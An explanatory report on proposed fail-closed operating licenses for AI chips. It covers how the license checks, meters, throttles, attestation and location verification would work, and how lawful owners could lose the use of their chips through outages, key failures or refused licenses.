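# Fail-closed hardware licensing for AI accelerators and its availability risks

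## What operating licenses for AI chips are, and why they would fail closed

An operating license for an AI chip is a small digital file that lets one particular chip run for a limited time or a limited amount of work. An outside authority signs the file, and the chip checks the signature. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until a new license arrives. Researchers have proposed such licenses since January 2024, mainly as a way to make smuggled chips useless. A lawful owner's chip would also stop or slow down if a new license failed to arrive.

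### The chips, the export controls and the smuggling

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best-known kind is the data-center graphics processing unit (GPU), such as Nvidia's H100. Developers of the most capable models connect huge numbers of these chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of one developer that uses more than 100,000 H100s for training. They also explain why governments that want some control over AI focus on chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate their design and manufacture.

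The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, citing concerns that include military use, surveillance, cyberattacks and biological weapons. A year later, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions with a rule published in the Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which changed the technical criteria for which chips are controlled. The 2023 changes also extended the licensing requirement to dozens of other countries that officials suspected of passing chips to China.

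These rules are hard to enforce once a chip has left the factory. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a typical case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Investigators can take years to uncover what a shell company does, and setting up a new one takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars.

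It is uncertain how many chips are smuggled this way, because the only known cases are those that were caught. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for stopping this smuggling, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained. After the first sale, BIS has no reliable way to locate a chip, let alone reach it.

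### Four mechanisms that press coverage confuses

Much of the public discussion conflates four different things: export licenses, location verification, remote "off" commands and operating licenses. For example, Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* opens with a line about methods that can show where a chip goes and even restrict where it runs, although finding a chip and stopping it are separate functions. The word "license" adds to the confusion because it is used for both export licenses and operating licenses.

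An export license is a government's legal permission to ship a chip abroad. A company applies in writing, and BIS decides only after reviewing a complete application with its supporting documents. The chip holds no copy of this license and works the same without it. O'Gara and colleagues explicitly say that the digital license a chip reads has nothing to do with export approval.

Location verification checks roughly where a chip is. In the version CNAS describes, servers in known places exchange a short signal with the chip, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far the chip can be from them. That might be enough to confirm that a chip is outside China. If the result is suspicious, an official can investigate, but the chip keeps computing in the meantime. Jacob Feldgoise, who studied the method at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner that its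 value lies in producing leads for investigators and raising smugglers' costs.

A remote "off" command, which the press often calls a kill switch, is a message instructing a working chip to stop. It works only if the chip receives the message and acts on it.

With an operating license, the authority instead repeatedly sends a chip permission to keep running, and stops the chip by withholding that permission. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, describes turning off an AI system this way.

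Of the four mechanisms, only an operating license stops a chip that receives no further messages. The chip keeps running under an export license, under location verification, or if it is designed to wait for an "off" command. Under location verification, however, a loss of contact may prompt an investigation.

A government could combine licensing with location verification, for instance by renewing licenses only for chips that have passed a location check. A location error that would otherwise lead an inspector to question the owner could then stop the chip from working.

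### Signatures and firmware

The main designs use public-key signatures to stop smugglers from forging operating licenses. The issuing authority uses a secret number, the signing key, to compute a short string of digits, the signature, from the text of the license. Anyone can use a second number, the public key, to check that the signature matches the text and was made with the signing key, but the public key cannot be used to produce new signatures. The check fails if a smuggler changes even one digit of the license.

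The chip therefore needs to store only the public key. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers this a major advantage because an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret that could be used to forge a license.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware before ordinary programs load. It is an obvious place for a license check, but a smuggler could try to bypass the check by replacing the firmware. The usual defense is secure boot, in which the chip runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. According to Nvidia documentation quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), the H100 already has this feature. Such a system depends on two signing keys, the manufacturer's for firmware and the authority's for licenses, and lawful users need both keys to remain secure.

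### Why the designers chose to fail closed

An electric lock on an office door fails open if it needs current to hold the door shut, because a power cut then lets anyone in. It fails closed if it needs current to release the bolt, in which case a power cut keeps out even an employee with a valid card. The right choice for a door depends on whether it is worse to admit a burglar or to shut out the staff.

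Computer security textbooks list three basic goals: secrecy, so that outsiders cannot read protected information; integrity, so that they cannot alter it; and availability, so that people entitled to use a system can use it when they need it. A license that fails closed gives up some availability in exchange for control. The designers know this, and one of Petrie's security goals for the 2025 design is that nobody should be able to exploit the licensing circuits to block legitimate use.

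Petrie argues that licenses should fail closed because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. A smuggler would presumably arrange all three. An "off" command would reach the chips of cooperative owners, who could be asked directly to turn them off, but would miss the smuggled chips it was meant for. Permission to operate therefore has to lapse by itself. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving.

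The argument is good as far as it goes, but it means that a network outage can also shut down a lawful user's chips. A smuggler's shielding and a storm that brings down a lawful user's network have the same effect on a chip, which receives no valid license. If the designers let the chip keep running through the storm, it will also keep running behind the shielding. They can choose how long the chip waits before shutting down, but a longer wait gives the smuggler the same extra time as the lawful user.

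One way to soften this is to let a chip keep running at reduced capacity after its license expires, as O'Gara and colleagues allow. That would help owners whose work can run slowly, but it would also let smugglers keep using their chips.

Another option is to put the mechanism in fewer chips. The argument from shielding applies to chips that might end up in hostile hands, and is weak for a chip in a known building whose owner responds to inquiries. O'Gara and colleagues mention exports to countries with a heightened risk of theft or diversion as one case for licensing. But a manufacturer cannot tell in advance which chips will be smuggled, so any such boundary will include many honest buyers and miss some dishonest ones.

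CNAS suggested in December 2024 that licensing could control access in a manner "consistent and predictable to the end user." The meter on the chip fits that description because it counts down at a known rate, but the supply of new licenses fits it less clearly because it depends on networks, keys and officials that the user does not control.

### Where the idea came from

The American government invited proposals of this sort when it revised the export controls in October 2023. It asked for technical solutions, built into hardware, that could limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from some of the restrictions. Chip companies could then possibly sell again in markets they had lost.

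CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, introduced the phrase "operating licenses" to this debate. It distinguishes verification, in which a chip's user proves something about how the chip is used, from enforcement, in which the chip stops working, and it classes operating licenses as enforcement. The report describes a dedicated security module on each chip that would stop the chip from working without an up-to-date license key from the manufacturer or a regulator, and compares this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

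The second report came from RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, where Gabriel Kulp and colleagues worked on a closely related scheme. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, later summarized it as having three parts: a license that specifies how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that restricts the chip once the license is used up.

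RAND's term for this, "offline licensing," is still used, but it can mislead. "Offline" means that the chip needs no live connection, since its owner can fetch a license by other means and load it. The chip still needs licenses from the authority.

James Petrie has proposed two designs for such licensing. The 2024 design puts the license check in firmware, so a manufacturer could add it to some existing chips through an update, perhaps within a year. Petrie conceded that it would remain open to physical attack. To address that weakness, the 2025 design spreads thousands of small checking circuits through a new chip. Each circuit can block some essential operation, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the processor around them. Neither paper settles who should decide which owners get licenses.

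A blogger, struct (2024), read the CNAS and RAND reports that April and found their proposals conceptually very close to digital rights management, the copy protection used on films and games.

All of these are proposals. Some commercial products, such as Intel On Demand, use licenses to unlock features of a chip, but no public record shows a government requiring AI chips to stop without a current operating license. The closest American measure, the Chip Security Act, was still a bill in early December 2026. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip measures that lawmakers wanted in the year-end defense bill. The act is about finding chips rather than licensing their operation, and would require inspections, company attestations or location signals, according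 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Four ways to lose a lawful chip

If a government adopted operating licenses, owners who had done nothing wrong could lose the use of their chips because of an outage, a key failure, an attack or a refused license.

An outage can be accidental. The authority's servers could go down, a cable could break, or the checking circuit on the chip could have a defect, which Petrie acknowledges is possible. The chip then runs only until its allowance is used up.

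Key failure means the loss or theft of a signing key. Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the key that signs licenses would permanently disable the chips that depend on it. Theft has a slower effect. The thief can issue licenses at will, so the authority may have to retire a key that lawful chips still rely on.

In an attack on availability, or denial of service, the attacker tries to stop chips from working by keeping valid licenses from reaching the people entitled to them. The attacker is not trying to run chips without permission.

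Refusal of a license is an awkward case because the system is working as designed. In 2024, Petrie listed as a benefit that regulators could revoke the use of chips simply by not issuing new licenses, and could hold licenses back more broadly if an AI system turned out to have a very dangerous capability. A delay that broad would also stop owners with no connection to that system from using their chips.

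## How a chip checks its license and stops without one

Small design details determine whether an outage stops a lawful owner's chip. These include whether the chip can store a license for later use and what data it keeps after a power cut. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest published design, which is for chips that already exist.

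### From power-on to halt

The sequence starts with secure boot, when the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. It also compares the firmware's version number with a stored minimum that can only rise, so an owner cannot go back to an older version that had no license check. The authority's public key is part of the firmware, so replacing that key would invalidate the manufacturer's signature and the chip would not start.

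Once the firmware is running, the chip looks for a license in non-volatile memory, the kind that keeps its contents without power. The license is a small file containing a device ID, a license ID, a number of clock cycles and the authority's signature. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, which ticks more than a billion times a second. The chip accepts the license only if it passes four checks:

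- The device ID is the chip's own, so one license cannot run a thousand chips.
- The license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has already used, so nobody can use the same license twice.
- The number of cycles makes sense (a negative number fails).
- The signature matches the authority's public key.

Because the chip accepts only a license with a higher ID than the last one used, an operator who mistakenly loads licenses out of order can permanently lose a valid one. For example, if an operator holds licenses 11 and 12 and loads 12 first, the chip will never accept 11. Petrie does not mention this side effect.

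If the license passes, the chip records the license's ID in secure memory and adds the license's cycles to a meter, which holds the chip's usage allowance. The chip then works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. Petrie would like chips to store several licenses to avoid needless interruptions. If the chip finds none, it sends an error message requesting more and does no computation until one arrives. The design has no grace period or slow mode. In a large training run, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results, one halted chip can hold up all the others.

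Petrie chose to count clock cycles because they roughly track time in use and every AI chip can already count them. But the counter includes cycles when the chip is doing no work, so an idle chip with its clock running would presumably use up its license too. Chips probably have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering with the meter. This only works if a mismatch carries a penalty, and the suggested penalty is to cancel the rest of the current license. A faulty clock in a lawful chip would trigger the same penalty.

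### How long one license lasts

The example license in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 clock cycles, but the paper does not give a clock rate. At an assumed rate of 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 gigahertz), the license would last just under a week:

10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The same license would last 8.3 days at 1.4 gigahertz and 5.8 days at 2 gigahertz. Chips change speed with load and temperature, so an owner could not predict to the hour when a license would run out.

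The way a chip records used licenses can also limit how many it can accept. An owner could rewrite a record kept in ordinary flash memory, so Petrie prefers tiny on-chip fuses, which the chip can burn only once. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these available. If each license burns one fuse and lasts 6.8 days, 100 fuses would last about 680 days. For 100 fuses to last five years, each license would have to last more than 18 days.

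Petrie accepts that a shortage of fuses may require larger licenses. But that shortage would be an odd basis for deciding how to balance keeping chips running during an outage against stopping smugglers.

### What a restart costs

Switching the chip off erases the balance on its meter. The chip has already recorded the license as used, so the owner cannot load it again. An owner who restarts a chip one day into a 6.8-day license loses the other 5.8 days and needs a new license. A chip restarted every day would use seven licenses a week instead of about one, and at one fuse per license, 100 spare fuses would last 100 days. To preserve the balance, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot.

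A lawful owner can prepare for restarts by keeping spare licenses on the chip. Regulators may limit the number of spares, because a stockpile would let an owner keep computing after they stopped issuing licenses. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more. The chip would supply this proof through remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant party a signed report that proves its identity and software state.

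For chips that may lack suitable secure memory, Petrie describes a variant in which the chip must obtain permission every time it starts. The chip generates a request containing a nonce (a number used once), and the owner sends it to the authority, which signs and returns it. The chip then allows a set number of operations before it must repeat the exchange. An old permission can't be reused because each request contains a new nonce.

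The authority could sign at once for chips on an approved list, so the owner might hardly notice on an ordinary day. But the owner cannot keep a spare license for emergencies, because the authority cannot sign a number that does not exist yet. A power cut of a few seconds would leave the chip idle until the authority replied.

### Thousands of small checks

In Petrie's 2025 design, each of the thousands of checking circuits, or security blocks, goes through the whole procedure by itself:

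1. At power-on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authority.
3. The authority signs a separate license for each nonce.
4. The block checks its license against a public key that is part of the circuit itself. If the license is valid, the block adds to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one for every operation that the block lets through. At zero, the block stops.

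The essential job that a block controls can be very simple. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks might do addition. When a block stops, its job doesn't get done and the chip's results are wrong.

The chip counts operations rather than clock ticks, so an idle chip would keep its allowance as long as the power stayed on. A restart is worse than in the firmware design, where the owner could restart with a spare license, because every block in this design returns to zero and needs an answer to a new nonce.

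Petrie argues that the blocks would take up very little of the chip. A published circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, the building blocks of digital circuits. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator adds fewer than 100 gates. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the sum is:

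10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

This argument is convincing about the number of transistors, but it leaves out the work of fitting thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout, which Petrie concedes could complicate the chip's design.

The larger drawback may be reduced reliability. Although an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks, a lawful owner needs practically all of them to work. If each block independently has a probability p of being defective, the chance that all 10,000 work is (1 − p)^10,000. About 1% of chips would contain a bad block if one block per million were defective, and almost 10% would if the rate were one per 100,000. Petrie gives no defect rate, but says that engineers could control the risk with techniques they already use for other circuits. Manufacturers can also switch off some faulty parts of a chip before selling it, so the actual losses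 might be smaller.

The authority would also have to sign far more licenses. Petrie assumes two licenses per block per day. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, that comes to 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Under the firmware design, with one 6.8-day license per chip, the same chips would need fewer than two signatures a second. At 230,000 signatures a second, the authority would have much less room to fall behind before lawful chips start to stop.

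Petrie would mix in other kinds of block in case one kind has a flaw. One kind replaces the random nonce with a block number and a counter, and needs about 2,000 fuse-like bits to record daily licenses for five years. Because the counter is predictable, the authority could sign licenses ahead of time, which is impossible with a random nonce. Another kind uses secret keys shared with the authority.

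The most unusual kind of block uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each license reveals the 50 bits specified by the nonce. Every license therefore uses up some of the secret. Petrie allows for about 100 licenses in five years, assuming the owner does not restart the chip often. If every kind of block controls something essential, the chip needs valid licenses for all of them, and a failure in any one could stop the chip.

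### What to count, and how to slow a chip down

Both of these designs count one quantity and stop the whole chip. The RAND scheme of Kulp and colleagues, as O'Gara and colleagues summarize it, allows more options. The meter could count running time, energy, arithmetic operations or the volume of data moved to memory or between chips. The throttling could restrict one capability, such as memory transfers, or all of them.

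What the meter counts affects which lawful users run out first. For example, a meter on data moving between the chip and its host computer would count the copies that developers save during training so that they can resume after a crash. An owner who saved more often would exhaust the license sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. This suits the paper's aim of preventing training runs above a certain size, but an operation count is a poor guide to how many days a particular owner's license will last.

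According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the RAND scheme cuts a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. A job that normally takes a day would then take 100 days. For most owners this is about as bad as a halt, although it might let them save unfinished work.

A milder throttle is possible. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested several in a detailed simulation of the Nvidia A100, an older data-center GPU. They cut the chip's memory-system resources in steps, down to an eighth of the normal level, while the simulated chip ran typical language-model operations. The largest cuts to individual resources of the cache, the fast memory on the chip itself, reduced performance by about 80%, so a day's job would take five days. A smuggled chip would still run at a fifth of its normal speed, which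 may be too fast for an export control.

The effect depended heavily on the kind of work. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size slowed a model's reading of its prompt by up to 80% but had a negligible effect on how fast it wrote its answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing instead. A regulator could therefore slow one kind of work and spare another, but a license scheme meant to slow every AI workload would have to combine several throttles. Ma and Forzani designed their throttles to respond to dangerous behavior by an AI model rather than to an expired license, and they object to switching off a whole chip because this also stops unrelated work.

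### Licenses for some activities only

The designs so far require a license for all use of a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called flexHEG that could be more selective. It seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a second computer, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that goes in or out. The guarantee processor could require a license only for very large training runs, or even only for one specific run. It could also require a license for any use, which would make it a remote off-switch like the others. Its rules could list activities that need no license.

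A selective license would protect many lawful owners from an outage at the authority. If only the largest training runs need a license, a hospital could keep using its chips to run an existing model during the outage. The check is more complicated, though, because the guarantee processor has to identify what the chip is doing rather than just count cycles.

FlexHEG licenses can have a time limit. The time left before an end date runs down even while the chip is switched off, unlike a work allowance. The device must also keep track of the time, and O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks among the components that hardware mechanisms may need. A clock that ran fast could end a valid license early.

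A flexHEG device might need firmware updates as well as a valid license to keep running. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installs an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. The security module that CNAS (2024) sketched similarly requires valid, up-to-date firmware and, where one applies, a current license. In both designs, a lawful owner's chip stops if either a firmware update or a required license doesn't arrive.

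The enclosure adds a risk of permanent loss. If its sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets and could also burn fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. An expired license is easier to fix. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely, but rough handling in transit, for example, could still cause a false alarm.

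Ansari compares a single guarantee processor with the thousands of blocks in the 2025 design. The single processor is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose by passing all its traffic through one. A failure could affect more than one chip, since Petrie and colleagues allow several AI chips to share an enclosure and a guarantee processor.

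### A slow loop and a fast loop

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) proposes a licensing scheme for AI agents, programs that act with some independence. It separates the decision to grant a license from the routine work of enforcing it, and lets the people affected by an agent help decide whether it may run. The decision is made in a slow, online loop. At the end of each period, the authority signs a license that names the model, a budget, a time window and the rules that apply.

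The fast loop is local and offline. The device subtracts from the budget each time the model runs, and halts when the budget runs out or the time window closes. Chandra and colleagues insist that nothing in this loop may depend on contact with the authority. They also note that the budget has to be in a unit hardware can measure, such as operations, running time or tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes.

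Petrie's designs already have the same separation, since the chip counts by itself between licenses, but the August proposal makes it an explicit requirement. This helps availability because a brief network fault cannot interrupt work in progress. However, the device still needs new licenses to keep running. It stops when the budget runs out or the window closes, so an owner who has used only half the budget when the window closes loses the rest.

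Chandra and colleagues also want a halt to be a pause with a review and due process rather than an instant kill switch. This is hard to reconcile with a license that stops the device automatically on expiry, unless the review ends before the license expires.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it meters | What survives a restart | Licenses in advance? | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
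| 2024 firmware design | Clock cycles | Unused licenses and the record of used ones, but not the rest of a part-used license | Yes, if the chip has room to store them | All computation |
| 2024 variant without secure memory | A set number of operations | No allowance | No, each start needs a new reply | All computation |
| 2025 design with security blocks | Operations in each block | No allowance in the main version | No, the block must first issue its nonce | The job each block performs, and so the chip |
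| RAND scheme | Time, energy, arithmetic or data transfers | Depends on the chip's memory | Depends on the license format | Nearly everything (performance falls to 1%) |
| FlexHEG | Time, or specific activities | Not specified, but an end date still applies | Not specified | Selected activities or all use |
| August 2026 two-loop proposal | Operations, tokens, running time or uses of tools, within a time window | Not specified | Yes, for one period | The device |

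For a lawful owner, how a chip prevents license reuse matters more than which meter it uses. The chip can record which licenses it has used, which takes secure memory but lets the owner keep spare licenses. Or it can issue a new nonce for each license, which needs no permanent record but requires the owner to contact the authority after every restart.

The difference also matters at sites that keep their computers off the internet for security. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that licenses could arrive there on physical media, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes licenses that are checked offline and renewed by physical delivery. This is straightforward under the firmware design, because the owner sends the authority a list of device IDs once and a courier can then bring a batch of licenses.

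With random nonces, the courier has to take the nonces out and bring the licenses back. Secure sites may be reluctant to let any data out, and Petrie acknowledges that exporting nonces could raise fears of leaks. The paper puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is enough for a chip with several hundred blocks, but a chip with 10,000 blocks would have to export 160 kilobytes.

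### What engineers have built so far

Many of the parts needed for license checks already exist. Besides secure boot, the H100 has counters for operations, data transfers and power use, according to Ansari. These counters are for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so they would need more protection. Petrie points to Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining and thinks license checks would probably be simpler, because they do not need to recognize what the chip is working on.

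Existing products are weak evidence of how a full licensing system would behave. A customer who does not buy a feature through Intel On Demand still has a working processor, and the mining restrictions did not require regular renewal.

The complete mechanism is much less advanced. Ansari rates on-chip metering and built-in off-switches as requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Chandra and colleagues write more optimistically that hardware mechanisms "now prototype an enforcement substrate," but for licensing and flexHEG they cite the design papers rather than a working device. Their own proposal is a mathematical model. Ma and Forzani tested their throttles only in simulation, and the tests did not include license expiry or renewal.

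The firmware design should be the quickest to try. In 2024, Petrie estimated that it would take about three months to build a proof of concept and six months to build a more robust version. The estimate was rough because chip companies do not publish the relevant details. Two years later, Ansari's review of the field listed no working prototype. Testing one could show how often lawful chips halt by mistake and how long they take to recover.

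## How the authority identifies and locates a chip

An operating license works on only one chip, so the issuing authority must know which chip a request concerns and whether its owner is entitled to a license. The simplest arrangement is a registry that matches each chip's device ID with an approved owner. Under Petrie's firmware design, the authority could sign licenses from this registry without receiving any data from the chip.

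However, the authority cannot tell from a list alone whether the chip still runs the official firmware, has used up its last license or has left the buyer's country, so it needs evidence from the chip. Each check makes smuggling harder but also adds another way for the authority to wrongly refuse a lawful owner.

### Remote attestation step by step

Nvidia already runs a remote attestation service for its data-center GPUs. Customers use it mainly for confidential computing, which protects their data even from the company that operates the machine. Before sending secret data to a rented GPU, they can check that it is genuine and unaltered. The service does not issue operating licenses, but an authority that wanted evidence from chips would need something similar.

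Attestation works roughly like this:

1. At manufacture, each chip gets its own secret key, which should never leave the chip. The manufacturer signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When someone wants to check the chip, their software sends it a fresh nonce, which rules out an old report.
3. The chip takes measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. It puts them in a report with the nonce and signs the report with its secret key.
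4. The verifier, the service that judges the report, checks the signature, the nonce and the chain of certificates leading back to the manufacturer. It also asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that the manufacturer publishes for approved software.
6. If everything matches, the verifier issues a signed token that other systems can check.

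In practice, checking a chip's attestation report takes three online services. The Remote Attestation Service evaluates the report, and Nvidia says it works with one service for reference values and another for certificate status. A wiki page of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, shows that the reference values have separate entries for each driver and firmware version. A chip with good software can therefore fail the check if its version is not listed.

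Nvidia's confidential-computing mode has a feature close to a license check. The GPU will not run any work until the user or the user's management software sets it to "Ready." It does not become ready automatically after passing attestation. Under a licensing scheme, the authority would make this decision instead of the customer.

Researchers have shown physical weaknesses in attestation hardware, so a valid report is good evidence of a chip's identity but not proof. CNAS warns that manufacturers do not usually design such commercial mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

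### When the attestation service does not answer

If the network fails during a check, Nvidia's software retries and, if the problem continues, returns an error code. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to ensure their network is reliable, but this does little to help if the fault is at Nvidia's end.

The Python edition of the *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists separate error codes for different failures. Code 5001 means the verifier could not query the certificate-status service. Code 5003 means the service returned an unknown status for the certificate. Code 5008 means the verifier could not download the reference values. In each case the user gets the code and an empty result.

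None of these errors is evidence that anyone has tampered with the chip, and an authority could treat them differently from a revoked certificate, which has its own code (5002). But if the authority signs licenses only after a successful check, the owner gets no license in either case.

An outage can also affect services that other companies run. Intel (2026) offers a combined check of a server's main processor and its Nvidia GPUs, and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's service issues no token, even if its own part of the check succeeded. The nonce can also expire during a long delay. Intel recommends that customers program their software to retry.

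Customers can run a verifier on their own premises, which removes one of the three dependencies, but the verifier still has to get reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

An account problem could also cut an owner off from attestation. Nvidia announced that from 15 August 2025 its attestation services would require an API key, a code that identifies the customer's account, and that it would limit the rate of requests without one. This is a normal way to protect a busy service, but for an owner whose chips need attestation to keep running, losing access could have the same effect as an outage of the service.

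Being unable to attest a GPU has limited consequences today because most work does not require attestation. The owner may be unable to use the GPU for confidential computing, but can still use it in ordinary mode, where the "Ready" step does not apply.

### How signal delay limits distance

Attestation identifies a chip the same way whether it is in Malaysia or Shanghai, so it does not show where the chip is. To find out which country the chip is in, the authority can time its replies to a server in a known location. The chip signs each reply with its private key so that another device cannot answer for it.

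The calculation relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds:

200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The island of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland. A cautious authority might allow for radio links, because signals travel about 50% faster through air than through fiber. That raises the limit to 1,500 kilometers, which still rules out Hainan.

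The chip is probably much closer than the limit suggests, because cables rarely run straight and every piece of network equipment adds delay. With several servers, the authority can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues also describe methods that estimate the most likely location from past measurements. These can be more precise, but unlike the speed-of-light limit, they depend on the network behaving as it did before.

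The result is accurate enough to tell some countries apart, but not to identify a building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate it attributes to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. A signal in fiber travels 20 miles (32 kilometers) and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even slight congestion would make such a precise measurement unreliable.

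This makes it difficult to locate chips accurately in border areas. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that satellite signals could locate them more accurately, but owners would probably have to install antennas, and the scheme's operators would have to pay for satellite access.

The method looks cheap away from borders. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That seems a reasonable price for generating leads. If a failed check could stop a data center, the authority would probably need more servers and people to handle disputes quickly.

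### What Fleet Intelligence does

The closest thing to a working system is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and operators of data-center GPUs. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. Nvidia says the agent sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, including power use, temperature, workload and hardware errors. A dashboard shows the operator which machines are overheating or underused.

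The service also uses attestation to check, daily or on request, that a GPU is genuine and unaltered. These checks cover only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation.

Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to a company statement reported in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026). Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and BIS audits use the records. Nvidia plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs.

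The locations shown on the dashboard are weak evidence by themselves. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, operators sort machines into "compute zones," such as a data center or country. A new machine stays "Unassigned" until someone chooses its zone, so a careless or dishonest operator could choose the wrong one.

Nvidia has also developed software that independently estimates a GPU's location. *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, an Outlook Business article relaying a Reuters report, describes how the software infers the GPU's country from attestation data and the delay of signals to Nvidia's servers.

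Nothing in Nvidia's documentation suggests that Fleet Intelligence can disable a GPU. The company describes the agent as read-only, says it does not change the server's configuration, and has published the source code so that customers can check. The user guide explains how to set up alerts and reports but includes no command to stop a chip. Fleet Intelligence labels a machine with a serious fault "Unhealthy", and the machine keeps running if the fault allows.

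### How lawful chips get refused

There seem to be no published figures for how often these checks wrongly reject a lawful chip. Nvidia's guides list the possible errors but not how often they occur, and O'Gara and colleagues treat how to reduce false positives in location checks as an open research question.

Even a very low rate could matter at a large site. Suppose that each check wrongly rejects one chip in 100,000, and that an operator has 100,000 chips. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a single round of checks is:

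1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

With daily checks, the operator would face about one wrongful rejection a day. Real errors may not be independent, since one bad software version can affect thousands of identical machines at once. The operator might have no trouble for months and then suddenly lose most of the site.

#### Repaired and resold chips

Nvidia has documented a case in which repairs caused attestation to fail. On some Hopper GPUs, the company repaired faulty memory by burning fuses that permanently disabled the affected channels. The GPUs still worked normally, but the repair changed their measurements. Drivers earlier than r550.127.05 did not recognize the change as legitimate, so attestation could fail.

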